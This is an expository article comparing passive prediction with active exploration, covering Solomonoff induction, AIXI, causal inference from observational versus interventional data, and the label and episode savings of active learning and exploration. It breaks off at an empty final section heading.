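# Active exploration and passive prediction: what an agent learns by choosing its observations

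## Predicting a fixed stream and acting in a world

In passive prediction, a learner only forecasts what comes next in a stream of data that its choices do not affect. An agent, by contrast, takes actions that help determine what it observes. Exploration means choosing an action at least partly for the information its outcome will give, so only an agent can explore. Statisticians, computer scientists and theorists of artificial intelligence study how the two kinds of learner differ in what they can come to know, how much data they need, and what they risk in getting it.

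A predictor can make decisions without being an agent in this sense. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) distinguishes passive problems from (re)active ones by whether the action influences the environment. Choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses doesn't change the weather, so Hutter counts that problem as passive. Medical treatment and chess are (re)active, because a wrong treatment may kill the patient and a bad move may lose the game. Hutter calls the analysis of (re)active settings "immensely more involved".

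Theorists have defined an ideal learner for each setting. Ray Solomonoff described a universal predictor in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, in 2000. No computer can run either exactly, but they are still useful because they separate the limits that come from a learner's position from those due to limited computing power.

### Forecasting a sequence

In the passive setting, a source emits symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, … from a finite alphabet. The symbols might be bits, letters or daily weather reports. Before each symbol appears, the predictor uses the earlier ones to assign a probability to every symbol that could come next. Let μ (mu) be the probability distribution that generates the sequence. Then μ(x) is the true probability that the sequence begins with the string x, and μ(b | x) is the true probability that b comes next after x. The predictor does not know μ, so it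 forecasts with its own distribution ρ (rho), using ρ(b | x) = ρ(xb)/ρ(x). Successive symbols need not be independent.

Forecasts are usually scored by log loss. When b arrives, the predictor's loss is −ln ρ(b | x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.01 if the predictor gave b a probability of 99%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss on a string x is −ln ρ(x). If the source is random, even a predictor that knew μ would have some loss. The excess loss from not knowing μ is ln μ(x) − ln ρ(x), and its average under μ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions agree.

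A predictor that does not know μ can hedge. It draws up a list of hypotheses, each of them a complete distribution ν (nu) over sequences, and gives every hypothesis a prior weight w(ν) above zero, with all the weights summing to at most one. It then forecasts with the weighted average, the Bayesian mixture ξ (xi):

```
ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(x)
```

After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by the probability ν gave that symbol, divided by the probability the whole mixture gave it. If the mixture contains only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "a fair coin", each with a weight of one half, then three 1s in a row raise the weight of "always 1" to 8/9, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 17/18.

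In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) recommend the smallest list of hypotheses that contains the true one, since every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight away from the others. A predictor meant for any kind of data cannot follow that advice very far, because it can safely rule out hardly any hypotheses.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Solomonoff's answer was to list every computable hypothesis and to weight each one by its simplicity. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer U print x. A million 1s in a row have a very short program. A million coin flips almost always have none much shorter than the record of the flips itself. Distributions have a complexity too: K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that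 specifies ν. Solomonoff induction is prediction with the mixture M, often called the Solomonoff prior:

```
M(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)
```

Each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight, but every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero. Hutter also gives an older definition, in which M(x) is the probability that the universal computer's output begins with x when its program is made of fair coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs again contribute the most. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, which would add only a constant to the bound below. Some programs stop printing after finitely many symbols, so M's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to slightly less than one, but the argument still holds.

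That argument is short. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any single term. If μ is computable, it is on the list, and so for every string x

```
M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)
```

This is the dominance inequality. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

```
ln [ μ(x) / M(x) ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2
```

The left side is the excess log loss that M pays on x, compared with a predictor that knew μ all along. Now average over the strings of length n that μ generates, and split the logarithm into one term per symbol:

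```
Σ_(t = 1 to n) E[KLₜ] = E[ ln μ(x₁…xₙ) / M(x₁…xₙ) ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2
```

E is the average under μ, and KLₜ is the KL divergence between the true forecast and M's forecast for symbol t, given the symbols before it. The right side does not depend on the length n, so the total expected error over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2. Leike (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same step for any predictor that dominates the true distribution. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, credits the convergence of M to Solomonoff's 1978 work and calls dominance the central ingredient of the proof.

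If the shortest description of μ takes 1,000 bits, the total expected error is at most 693, in the same units as the log losses above, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that averages less than 0.0007 per symbol. Large errors must also be rare. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* shows that the expected number of steps at which the squared Hellinger distance, a related measure of error, reaches a threshold ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the constant in the dominance inequality. With 1,000 bits and a threshold of 0.01, the expected number of such steps is at most about 69,300, even in an infinite sequence.

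Leike gives a simpler version of the proof for a deterministic source of bits. The predictor always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so M's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that probability at or above 2^(−K(μ)), so it can halve at most K(μ) times, and the predictor can make at most K(μ) wrong guesses.

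However, no program can compute M. K(μ) also depends on the choice of universal computer, and although changing the computer shifts K(μ) by at most a constant, that constant can be large. The bound limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Leike points out that on a deterministic computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function does.

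### An agent and its environment

At each step t in the active setting, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations are camera images and sensor readings, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

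A policy π is a rule that gives π(a | h), the probability of each action after each history. An environment ν is a rule that gives ν(e | h, a), the probability of each percept after each history and action. Multiplying the two rules in alternation gives the probability of a whole course of events:

```
P(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …
```

The factors in this product alternate between the agent and the environment, whereas in sequence prediction they all came from the source. The environment therefore takes actions as input and gives a distribution over percepts for each sequence of actions, but it assigns no probability to the actions themselves. This is written ν(e₁…eₙ ∥ a₁…aₙ), where the double bar separates the environment's percepts from the agent's actions. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones.

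The setting is more general than the one in most textbooks on reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from reward. Those textbooks usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Here, what comes next may depend on the entire history, the observations may hide most of what is happening, and some mistakes may be irreversible. The formalism is narrow in another respect, because it places the agent outside the environment and lets it influence the environment only through its actions. Leike calls this dualism. It suits a chess program but fits a robot poorly, since the robot's computer is part of the world in which the robot acts.

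The agent's aim is to collect reward over its whole future. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so theorists discount later rewards. The commonest scheme is geometric: for some number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a factor of 1 − γ in front keeps the total in the same range. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

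```
V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … ]
```

where the average runs over the futures that π and ν together produce from h onward. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of exactly 0.5. The choice of γ also settles how far ahead the agent looks: at γ = 0.99, all the rewards that lie 459 or more steps away make up less than 1% of the total weight.

A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value in ν after any history. An agent that knew its environment would only have to compute an optimal policy, which is a planning problem. The agents considered here do not know their environment, so they have to learn about it from the same steps in which they try to earn reward.

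### AIXI's formula, read from the inside out

AIXI treats an unknown environment as Solomonoff induction treats an unknown source. It forms a mixture, except that the hypotheses are now environments and take the actions as input:

```
ξ(e₁…eₙ ∥ a₁…aₙ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₙ ∥ a₁…aₙ)
```

The weights are again w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), over all computable environments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), the agent updates on each new percept by multiplying every environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then dividing by the mixture's probability for it. AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture ξ, so it acts as though ξ were the real environment while revising ξ with each percept.

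Hutter compresses the whole agent into one line, for a lifetime of m steps without discounting. At step k, AIXI's action is

```
aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q runs over all programs with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

The braces hold whatever each operator ranges over. U is the universal computer and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits.

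We read the formula from the right, starting with the sum over programs. This sum is for one complete life of the agent, meaning all its actions from a₁ to aₘ and all its percepts from o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Part of this life has already happened, and the rest is hypothetical. The sum adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) for every program q that prints exactly these percepts when given these actions as input. This excludes any program that gets even one past percept wrong, so the formula has no separate term for learning. The result is the weight of one possible future. Turning it into a probability given the past would mean dividing the weight of every option by the same number, which wouldn't change the agent's choice.

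The square bracket is the reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of that life. The formula multiplies this reward by the weight, and the sum over oₘrₘ adds up the products for every percept that could follow the last action. The total is that action's expected reward, up to the common factor. The maximum over aₘ selects the last action with the highest total. One step earlier, another sum averages these highest totals over the percepts that could come before the last action, and another maximum selects the best action at that point. The alternation continues back to the present, where the sum over oₖrₖ averages over the percepts that could follow the current action and "arg max" returns the action with the highest average. AIXI performs that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

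In AIXI's formula, each maximum is inside the sums over earlier percepts, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to commit at step k to a fixed list of actions, regardless of what it saw later. Because its plans are conditional, an informative action can raise the values of later maxima, and this is AIXI's only reason to explore.

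AIXI is optimal on average by construction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This guarantee is weaker than the bound for Solomonoff induction, which holds for each computable source separately. Hutter conceded in 2009 that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality and that its convergence results were much weaker than those for passive prediction.

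### How a language model is made

A language model is trained in both settings, one after the other. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a large body of existing text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters to lower its log loss on each next token. The model's predictions do not change which token comes next, so pretraining is passive sequence prediction. Genewein and colleagues regard it as a resource-bounded approximation to universal compression. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces the text itself. Its outputs are actions, and the prompts and any results from software tools are observations. A person, a program or another model scores the outcome, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This stage is an agent-environment loop because the model's outputs determine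 which outcomes are scored.

### Two buttons

A panel with two buttons is among the simplest environments in which an agent has something to discover. At every step the agent presses A or B and observes only the reward. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent does not know which, and assigns probability p to B giving 1. In Leike's classification this is a multi-armed bandit (a "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine), an environment in which the reward depends only on the latest action. A bandit's rewards are usually random, but here each button always gives the same reward, and the agent is uncertain only about which reward B gives.

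The agent's mixture contains two environments:

| Environment | Prior weight | A pays | B pays | Best policy | Value of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is good | p | 0.5 | 1 | always press B | 1 |
| B is bad | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0 | always press A | 0.5 |

With one step left, the agent compares 0.5 for A with an expected reward of p for B, and presses B only if p is above one half. One press of B also reveals whether B is good. A payment of 1 has probability p under the mixture and probability 1 if B is good, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of "B is good" by 1/p, which raises it to 1. A payment of 0 lowers that weight to 0. Both environments give probability 1 to a payment of 0.5 from A, so pressing A changes neither the weights nor p, however often the agent does it.

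## What a perfect predictor cannot learn from what it is shown

An agent that always presses A predicts its rewards perfectly and correctly values its own policy at 0.5. But if it started with p at 0.3, it still values the policy "always press B" at 0.3 after a million steps, although the true value is either 1 or 0. The same is true of a passive predictor that watches somebody else press A.

### What an agent learns on its own path

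The two-button agent is a simple case of a general theorem. Let μ be the true environment, and let the mixture ξ give it a weight w(μ) above zero. Leike proves that for any policy π

```
V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0   as the history h grows
```

with probability 1, provided that π itself produces the history by acting in μ. The agent therefore comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will earn. Theorists call this on-policy convergence. Claims about actions that the agent does not take are off-policy.

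The proof starts from the dominance inequality, which holds here for every sequence of actions, with w(μ) as the constant. Multiplying both sides by π's probabilities for the actions extends it to whole histories. ξ's forecasts of the entire future therefore merge with the true ones, meaning the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the two values can differ by no more than that gap.

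A bound on the forecasting errors shows where the untried actions drop out. The probability of a history contains the same factors from π whether the environment is μ or ξ. These factors cancel in the ratio, and the argument behind Solomonoff's bound then gives

```
Σₜ E[ Σ_a π(a | h) · KL(h, a) ] ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) )
```

Here h is the history before step t, and E averages over the histories that π and μ produce together. KL(h, a) is the divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's forecast of the percept that would follow action a. The bound multiplies each error by π(a | h), the probability that the agent takes the action. If that probability is zero, the product is zero however wrong the forecast is, so the bound does not limit the error. If the policy gave every action a probability of at least ε at every step, the total expected error for each action would be at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε.

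Leike points out that on-policy convergence does not make the agent's policy good. Another policy may earn far more in the true environment, but if the agent underestimates that policy's value, it may never follow it and so never receive the percepts that would correct the estimate.

Trying every action is also not enough when rewards depend on long sequences of actions. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) construct two environments with the actions "up" and "down". In the first, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0. The second is identical until some step T, but after T, once the agent has chosen down enough times in a row, down gives a reward of 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the run has to be 29 steps long. An agent that sometimes tries down, but never 29 times in a row after step T, receives the same rewards in both environments.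 In the second it gets at most 0.5 per step, while a policy of always choosing down would have a value of at least 0.75.

### Seeing and doing

A learner can also go wrong even when the record has many cases of every action, if someone else chose the actions for reasons the record omits. For a treatment X and an outcome Y, the observational distribution P(Y | X = x) gives the probability of each outcome among cases where X happened to be x. The interventional distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) gives the probability of each outcome if someone sets X to x, whatever X would otherwise have been. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

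*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines both distributions exactly, using a structural causal model. The model has unobserved background variables, which follow some probability distribution. It also has a function for each observed variable, which computes that variable from background variables and other observed ones. Running all the functions produces the observational distribution. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged. Running the altered model produces the interventional distribution.

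In one of their examples, someone rolls two dice and reports the sum X and the difference Y. A sum of 2 means two ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1. If the person instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the report does not affect the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is only 1/6.

The double bar in ν(e ∥ a) marks the same distinction, so each environment in AIXI's mixture is a hypothesis about what follows when the agent intervenes. A predictor of recorded histories instead treats the actions as more symbols to predict.

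### The same records, opposite advice

*Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2011) gives a table of 80 patients, some of whom took a drug. Each patient also has a third recorded property, here called Z. We can treat the proportions as exact and ignore sampling error.

| | Took the drug and recovered | Took no drug and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Z = 0 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
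| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall, but less often within each row. Whether a doctor should give the drug depends on what Z is.

Suppose that Z is the patient's sex, with Z = 1 for men. Men are more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover with or without it, which is why the drug looks good in the bottom row. Half the patients are men. If everyone took the drug, half the population would recover at the men's rate of 60% and half at the women's rate of 20%:

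```
P(recovery | do(drug))    = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4
P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5
```

The doctor should withhold the drug.

Now suppose that Z is blood pressure after treatment, with Z = 1 for normal pressure, and that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The drug works partly by normalising blood pressure. Of the 40 treated patients, 30 have normal pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated. Comparing patients with the same pressure would leave out this benefit, so we should use the bottom row. P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.5 and P(recovery | do(no drug)) is 0.4, so the doctor should give the drug.

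A predictor that had learned the table perfectly would forecast outcomes equally well in both cases for patients who choose their own treatment. Data from more such patients would not help distinguish the cases, because both causal structures imply the same proportions. Knowing that Z came before the treatment would not be enough either. Pearl describes another structure in which one hidden factor influences Z and the choice of treatment, while another influences Z and recovery. In that structure, Z may come before the treatment, and the bottom row still has the right answer.

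### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is the norm. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The third layer contains counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment. A model's higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that matches the model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the models with any collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has three distinct layers with probability 1.

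For every causal model, without exception, some other model has the same observational distribution but different interventional ones. If the observed variables depend on one another, a single hidden variable can produce the same observational distribution. In the drug example, the hidden variable would have eight settings, one for each combination of drug, Z and recovery, with probabilities copied from the table. Each of the three observed variables would depend on the hidden one, and none would affect the others. The table would be the same, but 45% of patients would recover whatever the doctor did, since 36 of the 80 recovered.

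If the observed variables are independent, the second model adds an influence that cannot be detected from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery look like two separate tosses of a fair coin. In one model, the treatment has no effect. In the other, there are four equally common types of patient, and the treatment would cure one type that otherwise fails to recover. Patients of that type never take it, so the two models produce identical records, even though treating everyone in the second would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

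*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes cases like the two-button panel, in which models share the same history but respond differently to intervention. It treats such models as a finite, deterministic instance of the same problem.

Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses does not solve this problem. If two hypotheses give the record the same probability, the ratio of their weights remains the one set by the prior. The simpler causal structure may well be true, but no further data of the same kind can confirm it. A system that is simple to predict can also be very complex under intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of constant length can answer every observational question, but the answers to interventional questions take on the order of n² bits. Even infinite observational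 data would not supply the missing information. The result shows that good prediction need not bring knowledge of interventions, but because these are worst-case systems, it does not show how often that knowledge is missing.

### How many experiments settle a causal graph

A learner that can intervene can tell such structures apart. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) work out how many experiments are needed to find the whole causal graph of a system. The graph has no loops, and an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly influences.

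In each experiment, the experimenter randomises one or more variables, setting their values by chance so that their usual causes no longer affect them. If a randomised variable is still associated with one that was not randomised, the first must influence the second. But the experiment cannot show what normally influences the randomised variables, so one experiment cannot determine how every pair is causally related. Each pair needs one experiment that randomises only one of the two variables, and a second that randomises only the other or neither.

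If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any system of N variables, where N is more than two, and in the worst case no fewer will do. If an experiment may randomise many variables independently, the number falls to log₂ N + 1, rounded down. This is enough because the variables can be numbered in binary, with the k-th experiment randomising those whose k-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of them. A final round of passive observation supplies any second test still missing.

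For 16 variables, this means 5 rounds instead of 15, or 7 if the experimenter can randomise at most four variables at a time. The worst case is a system with an arrow between every pair of variables, where passive observation reveals none of the arrows' directions, though it can reveal some in other systems.

These counts rest on strong assumptions: no unmeasured common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample. Each experiment must also reveal exactly which variables are independent, so the counts don't include the number of cases each experiment needs.

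### When a record is enough

The causal hierarchy theorem still allows a passive learner to gain causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as ruling this out, since much of their field studies how to combine observational data with assumptions about causal structure. The record may also contain interventions that someone else made. If it includes one press of B on the same panel, a passive reader learns what reward B gives as surely as the person who pressed it.

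A randomised trial is the clearest case. Chance assigns the treatment, so no hidden cause of recovery can influence who receives it, and P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)) for the people in the trial. Someone who only reads the results therefore still obtains interventional data. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, match random sampling with the layer of seeing and randomised trials with the layer of doing. Natural randomisation, as when a lottery decides who gets a scarce drug, works in the same way if the lottery is unrelated to the other causes of recovery and the reader has grounds for believing this.

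Scientific writing reports the results of many experiments, so a language model's training text contains interventional evidence as well as observations. A model may not need labels showing which data come from interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a deep-learning system that inferred causal relations from data with unmarked interventions.

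Without randomisation, a learner may still identify an effect if the record includes the right confounders, meaning factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains the back-door criterion for choosing them. In the case of a single extra variable Z, the treatment X must not influence Z, and Z must block every path in the causal graph that ends with an arrow into X. Then

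```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)
```

The calculation for men and women above applies this formula. Sex meets the criterion, but blood pressure after treatment does not. Using the criterion requires knowing the causal graph, and that knowledge has to come from outside the table.

Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the adjustment can matter. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. In this population, only resistant patients have hypertension, so the physicians choose well, but their choices make the drug look good for everybody.

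A record that includes hypertension is enough to correct the error. Patients with hypertension make up 23.75% of the population, and all of them survive if treated. About 1.6% of the other patients survive if treated. The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 0.25, which is correct. It works only because physicians sometimes treat patients without hypertension. If they never did, the record would contain no survival rate for that group under treatment, and the formula could not be computed even with hypertension recorded.

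Assumptions about the form of the causal relationships can also replace experiments. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites one such case. If all relationships are linear, the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped) and there are no hidden common causes, observation alone determines the whole model. When X causes Y, subtracting X's linear contribution from Y leaves noise that is independent of X. Fitting X from Y instead leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. With Gaussian noise, the remainder is independent in both directions. Ibeling and Icard also prove that, in general, assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions cannot be verified statistically, so a learner needs some other reason to accept them, such as knowledge of how the data arose.

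A passive learner can also learn how to find causes it was never shown. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate an expert's recorded actions on systems of five variables, A to E. In each episode, the expert first set every variable in turn and watched the effects, then chose the intervention that would most increase a target variable. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The agent then acted for itself in systems where D strongly influenced E. It carried out the experiments, used the new link, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlations. In a follow-up test, observing the new system was not enough, and the agent had to make its own interventions.

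## How much more data passive learning needs

A passive learner may need an enormous record to learn everything it needs, because most entries repeat what it already knows. A learner that chooses its observations can skip the repeats. How much data this saves depends on how noisy the observations are and whether the learner can go straight to an informative situation or must first take actions to reach it.

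### Finding a threshold

A learner must locate an unknown threshold t, between 0 and 1, to within 0.001. Every point on the scale from 0 to 1 is labeled "yes" if it is at or above t and "no" if it is below.

A passive learner receives the labels of points drawn at random. It knows only that t lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so it has to wait for points to fall close to t. With a thousand random points, on average one falls within 0.001 of t on each side. An active learner asks about 0.5 first, then about the middle of whichever half must contain t, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to 1/1,024. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, for an error of ε, the number of labels needed is proportional to at least 1/ε for passive learning and to log(1/ε) for halving. For an error of one in a million, passive learning needs roughly a million labels and halving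 needs about twenty.

Nearly all the random labels add no information about t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere, the next point after k random labels has an average probability of 2/(k + 2) of landing in the gap where t could still be. These probabilities add up to about 13 over the first 1,000 labels, so on average the learner could have predicted the other 987 or so from the labels it already had.

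*Activized Learning* (2011) describes a method that avoids this waste. The learner collects m random unlabeled points, sorts them, and finds where the labels switch from "no" to "yes" by repeatedly halving the range, which takes log₂(m) + 1 label requests. It can then fill in the remaining labels and pass the complete set to any passive algorithm. For 1,024 points, it requests 11 labels instead of 1,024. The method still needs just as many points, so it is useful when examples are easy to collect but expensive to label, as with medical scans that a specialist has to read.

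### When choosing queries helps less

An active learner never has to use more labels than a passive one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out that it can always request the labels in the order they come and then do whatever a passive learner would do. But the exponential reduction in labels depends on each answer ruling out about half the remaining possibilities.

Suppose the answer is "yes" only inside an unknown interval and "no" on both sides of it. Until the learner finds a point inside the interval, each "no" rules out very little. If the interval is 0.1 wide, the learner can find it with ten evenly spaced questions, then locate each edge to within 0.001 with about seven halvings. An interval 0.002 wide may take 500 questions to find. Halving doesn't help during that search, so a passive learner would do about as well.

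Active learning keeps its advantage under moderate noise. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the learner can ask every question seven times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 0.3% of the time. Ten questions, or 70 labels, then locate t to within 0.001 with at least 97% probability. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) constructs another noisy threshold problem, in which an active learner needs on the order of log N · log log N labels and any passive learner needs on the order of N.

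The advantage shrinks when the noise is worst near the threshold, because halving moves the queries there. Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, describe this kind of noise with a number k. At a distance x from the threshold, the probability of "yes" differs from one half by an amount proportional to x^(k−1). If the constant of proportionality is 1 and k is 2, an answer is right 60% of the time at a distance of 0.1 and 51% of the time at a distance of 0.01. If k is 3, the figures are 51% and 50.01%.

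After T labels, the best active method has an excess error proportional to T^(−k/(2k−2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The excess error is the rate of wrong predictions beyond those that even the true threshold would make. Passive learning has a guarantee of T^(−1/2) whatever k is. Setting all constants to 1 gives the number of labels for an excess error of 0.001:

| k | Active learner | Passive guarantee |
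|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 63,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 11 | 285,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gap may be smaller than the last column shows, since a passive learner can do better than its guarantee when the noise is mild. As k grows, the active rate approaches the passive one, because the active learner is asking questions whose answers are almost as random as coin flips.

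In a harder case, no rule the learner is considering fits the data perfectly. For about twenty years, theorists did not know whether choosing queries always helps in this case. Hanneke (2025) proved that it does in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*. The leading term in the number of labels needed is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. The saving can therefore be large if that rule is wrong 1% of the time, but may be only a modest constant factor if it is wrong 40% of the time.

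### Records of sequential decisions

In the cases so far, the learner could ask about any point directly. An agent usually has to reach a situation before it can learn what happens there, and this can greatly increase the amount of data that passive learning needs.

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measures how much more data passive learning needs in problems with S states and A actions, played in episodes of H steps. A logging policy collects the data. It is chosen in advance, without knowledge of the environment, and does not change as results come in. The learner must then use the data to produce a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

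In a bandit, passive data is about as good as active data. Estimating one button's average reward to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² presses, so a logger that presses A buttons equally often needs about A/ε² presses in total. An active learner can drop bad buttons early, but in the worst case it must still test every button about as thoroughly.

In episodes of many steps, even the best logging policy needs a number of episodes on the order of

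```
A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²
```

When H = 1, passive learning needs the same number of episodes as in the bandit case. This number grows exponentially as the number of states and the length of the episodes increase together. If either stays small, the problem remains manageable. For example, with two actions and five steps, the exponential factor is at most 32. The number of episodes active learners need grows only polynomially.

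### A lock with twenty steps

Xiao and colleagues prove the bound with a combination lock. At each of 20 positions, one of two actions moves the agent to the next position, and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The right action at the last position opens the lock. There are 21 states, counting the dead end, so S − 1 and H are both 20.

A logger that chooses actions at random opens the lock once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) episodes on average. An active learner that sees where it failed needs at most 21 episodes. It repeats the actions it knows are right and guesses the rest. Each position has only two possible actions, so a wrong guess reveals the right one, and after at most 20 failures the learner knows the whole combination. Each first guess has an even chance of being right, so on average the learner fails 10 times and opens the lock in episode 11.

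The passive learner can also see in the log where each episode failed, but the logger never uses that information to choose its next attempt. Half of its episodes end at the first position and repeat the same information, and only about two in a million reach the last position. The active learner's advantage also depends on seeing where an attempt failed. If the lock showed only whether the full combination was right, an active learner would have to try combinations one by one, up to 1,048,576 of them.

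The factor of 1/ε² comes from noisy rewards. Suppose that two locks have the same combination, but opening the first gives an average reward of 2ε and opening the second gives −2ε, with noise of variance 1 in both. The learner should open the first lock and leave the second alone. Only episodes that open the lock help to tell them apart, and each of these adds just 8ε² to the KL divergence between the two possible logs. To choose correctly with a probability of at least 1 − δ in either case, the learner needs more than

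```
A^H · ln( 1/(4δ) ) / (8ε²)
```

episodes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21 million. An active learner could find the combination in at most 20 failures and then open the lock 68 times, which is enough to tell the two average rewards apart with 95% confidence. That makes 88 episodes.

No fixed logging policy can avoid the need for this extra data, because for any such policy there is a lock whose combination consists of the actions the policy chooses least often. A logger that picks one action 60% of the time at each position would take about 91 million episodes, on average, to open such a lock. Choosing actions uniformly therefore gives the best worst case. A nearly optimal logging policy doesn't help in the worst case either. An agent that never opens the first lock is already within 2ε of the best reward, but halving the remaining gap takes exponentially many episodes.

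The extra data isn't needed if the experimenter has a simulator and can start from any position, because trying one action at each of the 20 positions then reveals the combination. It also isn't needed if the person who made the log already knew the combination, because a single recorded episode would reveal it. Xiao and colleagues observe that the promising results in this field almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic and argue that it favours algorithms that exploit it.

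### Even the best data can be too little

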